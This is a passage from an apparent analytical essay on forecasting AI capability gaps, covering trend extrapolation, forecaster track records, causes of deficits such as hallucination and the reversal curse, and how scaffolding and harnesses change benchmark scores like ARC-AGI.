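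Neither line is reliable. If the success rates kept rising as they have, by the end of 2027 the agents would do better on long tasks than on short ones, which makes no sense. The other line relies on a three-minute change in an estimate that is itself extrapolated from two averages. OpenAI also warns that its staff may give agents different tasks as the models improve. If they now assign harder tasks, the figures understate progress.

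Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that a trend line needs a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has one. A small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A forecaster who only wants the date at which a score crosses a threshold can ignore what the steps mean, but still has to assume that the score changes regularly on some scale. Here two reasonable scales give dates almost six years apart. It is better to give weight to both than to choose one because its chart looks tidier.

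An average success rate can hide a weakness in one type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Someone forecasting when AI will gain an ability similar to one of these should extrapolate the success rate for that type of task rather than the overall rate.

### How forecasters have done

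In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI's progress on several tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and about 50% for June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. In log-odds, the score had risen almost four times as much as they predicted.

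The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found something similar. In 2022 it asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, typically said 2035 and put the chance of it happening by 2025 at 2.3%. AI experts typically said 2030 and put that chance at 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

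People close to the field have made the same mistake. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, even after it could win. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's harness, used fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, though its range starts at 1.3.

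Forecasts that set the date too early are just as easy to find, and Muehlhauser (2016) collected many of them. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and another 32% within fifty. All of these forecasts had turned out wrong by 2022. Muehlhauser also warns that the most notorious quotations make the period's forecasts look worse than they were. For example, a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising human-level intelligence in "three to eight years", but he denied saying it.

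Driverless cars and hallucination are more recent cases. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. In 2026 it still has far fewer. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that language models would largely stop hallucinating by 2025.

A forecast can also miss its date by much less than its critics expect. The *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 included a fast curve in which METR's 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 measured 25 minutes in August, one reader of tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times that by December. Naam dates the four-hour horizon to Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is a few months late.

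### A correction for each direction

Dividing the actual wait by the predicted one makes these forecasts comparable. A result below 1 means that the forecast was too slow.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on MATH (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 4 years | 10 months | 0.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (superforecasters) | 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 |
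| Mathematical Olympiad gold (AI experts) | 8 years | 3 years | 0.4 |
| Four-hour horizon at 80% (*AI 2027*) | 9 months | about a year | 1.3 |
| Chess champion (Simon) | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| A million robotaxis (Musk) | under 2 years | over 7 years | over 4 |
| Hallucination largely gone (Suleyman) | 2.5 years | over 3 years | over 1.3 |

The first four forecasts are about recent AI and tests that a computer or an official marking scheme can score. The geometric mean of their ratios of actual to predicted wait is about 0.4. For the other three, it is at least 2.7. But these cases are well known largely because the forecasts were so wrong, so a forecaster should correct by less than they suggest. Taking the square root of each mean halves the correction on a logarithmic scale and gives about 0.6 and 1.7. After rounding, and with some allowance for the waits that aren't over, this gives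 two thirds of the predicted wait for a deficit with an exam-like test, and twice the predicted wait for one that demands near-perfect reliability in the real world.

A trend line gives a single date, and the argument from a missing ability needs a curve. The missing piece is the spread. In the table, actual waits commonly differ from predicted ones by a factor of three or more in either direction. Suppose that a trend reaches the threshold in two years, and that there is a two-in-three chance that the true wait is between a third of the corrected estimate and three times that estimate. Assuming a bell curve for the logarithm of the wait gives these probabilities:

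| Chance of closing within | Exam-like test | No correction | Near-perfect reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 26% | 10% |
| 2 years | 64% | 50% | 26% |
| 4 years | 84% | 74% | 50% |

The evidence for the two corrections is thin. Two of the seven rows concern the same event, and the cases are not a random sample. Simon's forecast was about chess, where success is as easy to judge as on an exam, and moving it into the first group raises that group's average from 0.4 to 0.6. The average of all seven is about 0.9, which would barely change a forecast. AI has also taken longer than expected to pass some exam-like tests. For example, the Metaculus community gave a 90% chance that an image model would win Alexander's bet by the end of 2023, and none did.

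More cases would help, but forecasts about real-world abilities take a long time to settle. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) mentions winning a bet about autonomous vehicles that he made with a friend in 2010 and that came due in March 2026. Over the same sixteen years, forecasters could have checked dozens of predictions about test scores. The record therefore contains many more forecasts about test scores, which tend to underestimate the pace of progress, and someone who averaged all the forecasts would expect a deficit like driving to close earlier than it does.

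## Diagnosing the cause, and whether scale removes it

Forecasters can better judge whether a score will keep rising if they know why systems fail as well as how fast the score has risen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test in which researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. It answered two or three every time. The paper says this is likely because language models receive words in chunks called tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K. A larger model would receive the same chunks, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, spelled the word out one letter at a time and counted correctly.

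Most deficits seem to have at least one of six causes.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity or data | Scores rise steadily as models of the same kind grow | Scaling |
| Input format | The failure disappears when the same task comes in another form | Scaffolding that converts the input, or modest research |
| Training objective | Bigger models do no better, but a model of similar size with a different objective succeeds | Modest research |
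| Architecture | A proof, or success on short inputs and failure on long ones however much training the model gets | Scaffolding or modest research if extra steps get round the limit, otherwise a paradigm shift |
| No lasting memory | The system picks something up within a session and has lost it by the next | Scaffolding such as notes, or research into updating the weights |
| No feedback | The system does well where a computer can check the answers, and badly on equally hard work where nobody can | Modest research into judging answers, or slow collection of real-world results |

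Some of this evidence takes an afternoon to collect. For example, models did much better on Raven's puzzles when given descriptions instead of images, which suggested that the input was the problem. Other causes take a new training run to confirm. A deficit can also have several causes. Continual learning suffers from the lack of a lasting memory, but some people think that a model trained by imitation could not learn continually even with one, which would make the training objective a second cause.

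A diagnosis is more useful for ruling out remedies than for choosing one. The problem with DEEPSEEK came from the input format, but the remedy did not change the format.

### Problems that take many steps in a row

If someone lines up five numbered cups and swaps two of them at a time, a thousand times, most people would find the final order by following the swaps one by one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which does a lot of work in parallel and passes the results to the next. If it has to answer as soon as it has read the list of swaps, the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in a row.

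Theorists have turned this into a proof. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier results showing that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Most theorists believe that the cups problem falls outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that if the transformer rounds every number to a fixed precision, it is limited to AC⁰, a smaller class that provably excludes the cups problem.

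These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length. A thousand swaps can be handled with a shortcut: combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is just over a thousand, so a model with a hundred layers could in principle do it. A bigger model can therefore handle longer lists, but for any given model some list is too long. Other problems, such as repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after a division, seem to have no such shortcut.

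The limit disappears if the model may write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model runs another pass through all its layers for each word it writes, and each pass can use everything written so far. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for an input of length *n*.

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
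| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and they found no actual problem where it helps |
| About *n* | The cups, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can track |
| Any power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit with *T* logic gates by writing *T* steps. They also trained small transformers on the cups, on repeated squaring and on working out the output of a circuit. The models needed only a few layers when they wrote out steps, but needed a great many or failed altogether when they didn't. A 2026 overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, adds that a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, and so carry out any computation that a computer can.

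The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design, and they warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. The experiments suggest that training can find suitable weights, but they cover only small models on artificial tasks.

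The proof of the limit still holds. But by 2022 researchers were having models write out their reasoning, and Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks this way. A forecast based on the theorem that language models would not learn to solve long sequential problems would have been wrong, because the theorem was about a system that answers at once and people had stopped using the models that way.

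### What *Perceptrons* proved

The best-known case of this kind is Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron is an early neural network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

A landing light has two switches and should be on when exactly one is up. Suppose a model adds a weight for each switch that is up, *a* for the first and *b* for the second, and turns the light on when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. With both switches down, the total is 0 and the light must be off, so *t* cannot be negative. With one switch up, the light must be on, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the light is also on when both switches are up. No choice of weights avoids this, so more training data would not help.

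Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, which cover perceptrons that first run detectors on parts of the input and then add up what the detectors found. Such a perceptron can tell whether an odd number of inputs is on only if at least one detector looks at all the inputs. They also showed that a perceptron can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector sees only a small region of the picture.

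None of this applies to a network with another layer between input and output. For the landing light, one unit can detect that at least one switch is up, a second that both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first. People knew in 1969 that such networks could do the job, but they had no good method for training them. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help. Many readers took this guess as part of the proof, and the book helped to discourage American agencies from funding neural networks. The missing training method, backpropagation, spread in the 1980s.

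A proof can show that one kind of system will always fail, but how long the deficit lasts depends on whether anyone knows how to train a different kind. For perceptrons, the remedy took more than a decade. For transformers, it was available when the proofs came out, because the training data included many worked solutions that models could imitate.

### Why models hallucinate

The theory of hallucination in Kalai and colleagues has two parts. One covers the base model, which has learned only to predict text. Suppose it has to produce statements about people's birthdays. To do this without mistakes, it would have to be able to tell true statements from false ones. The paper proves that

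rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is true − corrections,

where the corrections are normally small after this kind of training. Nothing about a person's name gives away the birthday, so the model can only know the dates it has seen often enough.

The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the chance that the next one is new to the model. If 20% appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It learns from training how often people state birthdays, so it keeps stating them and makes up a date when it has nothing better. This would happen even if every sentence in the training data were true.

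The other part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has no information about someone's birthday, guessing still gives it a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, so it does better to guess than to answer "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, only one gave any credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident, and taking off nine points for a mistake. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it would score better by answering "I don't know".

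On this account the cause is mainly the objective. More data would teach the model more birthdays, but it would still guess the rest.

Others have argued that no remedy can fully work. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output as a hallucination, and prove that every model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. The idea behind such proofs is to list all possible models and imagine a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model then gets at least one answer wrong. But the theorem would hold even if a model made only one mistake in a trillion answers, so hallucinations could still be very rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*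 (2025) makes this argument.

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues would presumably count those refusals as mismatches, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. *Innovation* (2026) explains that under an even stranger definition, from an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. A lawyer can't use any of these theorems to find out how many citations in a brief are fake.

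In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. A model that got everything right would score 100. That month only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis reported that the best score had risen to 33 by April 2026 and to 44 by September. In November its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a best score of 54, even though the company had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

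Two of the November results fit the diagnosis well. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right, which implies about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones overall. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also made over four times as many mistakes, so its mistakes cannot simply come from a lack of knowledge, and it seems to guess more.

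Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. The lowest rate in September was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. Such a rate is easy to misread, because a model can get it by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

The deficit is shrinking because bigger models know more and better training makes them guess less. Whether it will close depends on what error rate is set as the threshold. A 5% error rate on hard questions would be excellent for a person in a quiz, but it is far too high for someone who has to rely on every answer. Giving the model a search engine helps, but the usual scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

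### The reversal curse

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. The model named a parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question.

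Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in GPT-4's training data, so Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled test with invented people. They trained GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. For other facts, the training sentences put the name first, and the model never produced the name from the description. It assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

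Size made no difference, even though the largest version of GPT-3 had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. More paraphrases didn't help, and neither did extra examples of other facts in both orders. But the model could easily reverse a fact that was in its context window.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that A makes B more likely. It would be sensible for B to make A more likely too, but that wouldn't improve the prediction the model is being trained on at that moment. The problem persists even with enormous amounts of text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, by which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. A rare fact may appear in only one order even in trillions of words.

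Changing the training objective helps, as it should if the objective is the cause. Two months after the problem got its name, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed questions where Llama, which learns by predicting the next word, scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues also saw large gains when they trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact.

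The most direct evidence comes from *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026). The researchers hid parts of each sentence during training and had the model fill them in. In tests on invented celebrities, this raised the score of a small version of Google's Gemma on reversed questions from about zero to 45%. BERT, an older type of model, reached 86%. When the researchers never hid the name that came first in the sentence, so the model never had to work it out from the rest, the scores fell back to zero.

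Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reduced the curse without changing the ordinary training objective, although many researchers had come to see it as a fundamental limit of models that predict the next word. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences don't mention whom Alice married, but a one-billion-parameter model trained with them answered up to half of the reversed questions, compared with almost none before.

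Whether models still have the deficit depends on how it is defined. Models given ordinary training still have it, at least at the small sizes tested in these two papers. A chatbot that can look up a page about Mary Lee Pfeiffer probably doesn't, since models can reverse a fact that appears in their context. Under a stricter definition, the deficit is gone only if the model stores a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for this inside their repaired models and found signs of two separate entries, one for each order, although their methods could have missed a more complicated link.

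The test also has to use facts that can be reversed. "Alice's husband is Bob" implies that Bob's wife is Alice, but "Rex is a dog" does not imply that every dog is Rex. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that careless tests can reward the second kind of inference.

A forecaster in 2023 who saw that model size made no difference would have been right to give up on scaling, but not on the other routes. The same experiments suggested that the training objective was the cause, and changing an objective usually takes only modest research.

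### How a diagnosis changes a probability

Suppose that a deficit has a 60% chance of closing within five years, judging by the base rate, and that a forecaster then identifies its cause. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. A chance of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and

new odds = old odds × (share of closed deficits with this cause) / (share of open deficits with this cause).

The fraction on the right is a likelihood ratio. If the cause is three times as common among deficits that stayed open as among those that closed, the ratio is 1/3 and the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, or a 33% chance.

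Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 past deficits, 60 closed within five years and 40 did not. The cause was behind 12 of the 60 (20%) and 24 of the 40 (60%). Of the 36 deficits with this cause, 12 (33%) closed, compared with 48 (75%) of the 64 without it. If the forecaster is only 70% sure of the diagnosis, the chance that the deficit closes within five years is 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 75%, or about 46%.

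A diagnosis can also raise the estimate. If a cause such as the input format were twice as common among the deficits that closed as among those that didn't, the odds would double from 1.5 to 3, a 75% chance.

A factor of three could come from a record like the fifteen cases compiled earlier. The training objective is arguably behind three of the six open deficits: hallucination, prompt injection, and famous quotations that need a new ending. It is arguably behind one of the eight that closed, modus tollens, since people often make the same mistake and the models may have copied it. The shares are 50% and 12.5%, which gives a factor of four. The factor would be 2.7 if prompt injection had a different cause, or two if the objective were instead behind one more of the closed cases.

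With so few cases, the usual 95% range around a factor of four runs from about 0.5 to 30. That range includes 1, so the record isn't enough to establish that this cause makes a deficit less likely to close. Some of the open deficits are less than five years old and may still close in time. Whoever assigns the causes also already knows how each case turned out. Researchers write papers about why hallucination persists, but few investigate why GPT-2 couldn't count trophies, so people are more likely to attribute deep causes to lasting deficits than to short-lived ones.

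For these reasons a forecaster should move the factor towards one. Replacing four with its square root, two, raises the chance from 27% to 43%. An experiment in which a remedy works, even on a small model, deserves more weight than any such count. After GLM's result in November 2023, for example, it would have been unreasonable to lower the odds of fixing the reversal curse because other deficits with the same cause had lasted.

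A forecaster also shouldn't apply the factor to a base rate drawn only from deficits with the same cause as the new one, because that would count the diagnosis twice.

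## Judging whether scaffolding can close the gap

Scaffolding is usually the cheapest way to try to close a gap, because nobody has to train a new model. Many people outside AI companies can therefore afford to try it. At the beginning of February 2026, Johan Land, an independent researcher, had the best system on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. He had built it in a few months with AI's help. It used ordinary commercial models, and running it on the 120 public puzzles cost him about $2,400.

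### Four things that scaffolding can replace

Tools can replace a weak skill. A model that multiplies badly can pass the numbers to a calculator and copy the result. This works if the weak skill is separate from the rest of the task and the model uses the tool at the right times. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a small language model trained to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translator. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on mathematical and factual questions, but having a translator did not improve its translation.

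Files can replace memory, and developers already use stored notes in place of continual learning. This works only if the notes contain what will matter later, which is hard to know when writing them. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on writing whole programs from scratch, with a harness that shortened the record of earlier work when it grew too long. This reduced the text the models had to read by 54% and 77%, but their scores fell by about five and four points, respectively. Hu and colleagues think the shortened records had lost requirements that the models still needed.

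Taking the majority answer from repeated attempts can make up for a model's unreliability, but only when the right answer is already its most common one. Suppose a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority is right 73% of the time with nine independent attempts, and 98% of the time with 101. If the model is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 27% and 2%.

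A checker can replace self-correction, but it has to be stricter when the model is right less often. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) points out that asking a model to criticise its own work assumes it can produce a usable critique, so the harnesses in that study run checks on the work instead. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of its attempts. With 100 attempts and a perfect checker, the model will find a solution more than 99% of the time. If the checker also accepts one wrong program in ten, it will accept about five right programs and nine or ten wrong ones, so a program that passes has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

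### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues measured what such techniques are worth in units of training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score when it uses a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score. Then

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

One of their examples is a 2021 experiment on mathematical word problems. A version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a copy of the model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This beat a version with 175 billion parameters that had no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training compute. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer required about 200 times as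 much compute to produce.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Having the model write out its reasoning produced a gain above 9 on many tests, at up to ten times the running cost. One agent that searched through many possible actions had a gain above 10, at about eighty times the running cost. Some of the techniques, including Toolformer's, involve retraining the model and so go beyond scaffolding.

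These figures are dated, since they come from GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of that period. Davidson and colleagues already found smaller gains from written reasoning in newer models. The measure is also limited for forecasting deficits, because if a model can't do a task at all without scaffolding, there may be no equivalent amount of training compute, so they gave no figure for agents that learned to play Minecraft or ran chemistry experiments.

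More recently, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured how the harness affects price, using a public leaderboard that runs 18 models on tasks such as programming and web browsing, usually with more than one harness. In the strongest cases, changing the harness cut the price of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a change is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. The choice of harness also explained more of the variation in their data than the choice of model. However, they call the analysis a first pass, and on some tests the same change of harness helped some models and hurt others.

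Large differences can also mean that one of the harnesses is bad. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from the same leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds because better software might raise them.

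### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The clearest current comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff read through some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to find out why it did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

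In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games it keeps private. By then, ARC Prize's standard harness let a model choose which notes to carry forward.

| Model and amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
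| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap at the maximum setting is almost as large. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

People who think the deficit has closed can point out that the better harness contains no hints about the games. It lets the model remember its own plans, as ChatGPT does, and human players also remember their plans from move to move. The model itself also improved greatly, since Sol had scored only 7.8% on the same hidden games with the standard harness. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

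The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's higher score to the harness. Astra had the same weights in both tests, and it scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning on the standard one. The article also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down.

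Both readings are partly right. Sol with the better memory and Astra with the worse one both stayed far below 99%. A forecaster who specified the permitted harness in advance knows which column to use. For other deficits, OpenAI's July experiment is more useful, because it shows that a low score can result from something as simple as deleted text. Anyone forecasting how long a model will keep failing at a task should first read a few of its attempts and check what information it had available at each step.

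The scores also don't show how far the ability extends. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had long said AI needed. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is.

### Land's 29 attempts

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system scored 72.9% on the hidden puzzles, at $38.99 each. On their own, two of the models it used scored lower: GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.40. The scaffolding added 20 points to GPT-5.2's score, for about 20 times the price.

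The system makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In eight it works from the coloured grids as text, in ten it works from them as pictures, and in eleven it writes a program that turns the input into the output. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and choose two answers, since the test allows two guesses.

Land's public run shows how much the method of choosing among attempts mattered. At least one attempt was right on 144 of the 167 questions. Majority voting would have picked a right answer on 120 of those, and the judges picked one on 127. The judges also solved one more question by combining parts of several wrong attempts. In one puzzle, twelve attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges picked the only attempt that was right. But they passed over a right answer 17 times, often because they preferred the majority's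 simpler interpretation.

Land expected better models to narrow his system's lead, and they soon did. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% without his scaffolding. When he submitted his system in December, it could do roughly what a single model could do a few months later.

### Where the gains run out

Programming agents show the same pattern. Hu and colleagues compared harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A harness called OpenHands beat a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The gain fell by more than half in log-odds too, so a ceiling on the scores does not explain the drop. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that the gap between the best and worst harness was 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about four for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. One likely reason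 is that companies now train models inside a programming harness, so the models may learn to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which the scaffolding used to do for them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes this explanation and reports that adding more structure by hand often made capable models perform worse.

How much a harness helps depends on the model and the task. When Hu and colleagues gave models newer and more open-ended programming tasks, only the stronger models could make good use of an elaborate harness. *JIT-Agent* (2026) tested software that designs a harness for each task, and it improved results for all 18 combinations of model and test. *HarnessX* (2026) also improved harnesses automatically. The weakest model gained most, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing on one test but a good deal on another.

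When scaffolding stops helping because the next model no longer needs it, the gap stays closed, but forecasters risk counting the same progress twice. If a forecaster extends the trend in the best models' scores and then adds 20 points for scaffolding, the result will be too high, because by then the models will have gained part of those 20 points without it.

Long tasks are a more serious obstacle. An agent that makes a fatal error in 1% of its steps will complete 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. Adding a checker that catches nine in ten of these errors raises the success rate to 90% on 100-step tasks and 37% on 1,000-step tasks. The agent can then do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, but it still fails at most tasks longer than that. Many of the puzzles that none of Land's attempts solved required a long chain of inferences, each of which depended on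 the one before.

Good scaffolding can also stop an agent from wasting effort. In one of Hu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to write a copy of an existing program. With a minimal harness, it tried out the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With a harness that included specialised helpers for exploring and testing, it tried out the original 43 times and passed 68%.

Programmers can run tests on their code, and mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for a legal strategy or a merger proposal. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested three harnesses, each with two models, on the work of investment bankers. The choice of harness had only a modest effect on quality but a large one on running time. This is only one study, but it suggests forecasters should not assume scaffolding will help office workers as much as it has helped programmers.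 Marcus also expects Astra to do best where someone can verify the answers.

Cost is often a temporary problem. If prices keep falling tenfold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a system that costs 20 times too much will be affordable in about 16 months. But lower prices won't make it possible to try something 29 times and keep the best result when each attempt has consequences, as in a negotiation.

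### Four questions for the forecaster

The base rate already includes deficits that scaffolding closed, such as those on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so the answers to these four questions should change the estimate only if the new deficit is easier or harder to close with scaffolding than the old ones. As a rough guess, a clear answer might multiply or divide the odds by 1.5, which moves a 40% chance to 50% or 31%. The answers overlap, so applying the factor once for each question would count some of the same evidence twice.

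1. Does the model succeed when a person supplies the missing piece by hand? Someone can do the arithmetic for it or paste in exactly the right notes. If it then succeeds, engineers only have to automate this help, and the probability goes up. If it still fails, the probability goes down, because a better calculator or filing system won't fix the problem.
2. Can a cheap and quick check tell good work from bad? The probability goes up if a program can run the check as often as necessary. It goes down if the only test is how a decision turns out a year later.
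3. How does success change with the length of the task? If the agent notices its errors and recovers from them, so that success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, the probability goes up. If it can do each step but rarely finishes the whole job, the probability goes down.
4. Does the same harness work on new tasks and with other models, at a price that could fall within the limit by the chosen date? If so, the probability goes up. If someone tuned the harness to one test, or it needs thousands of attempts at something that people can try only once, the probability goes down.

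## Estimating how much research a fix would take

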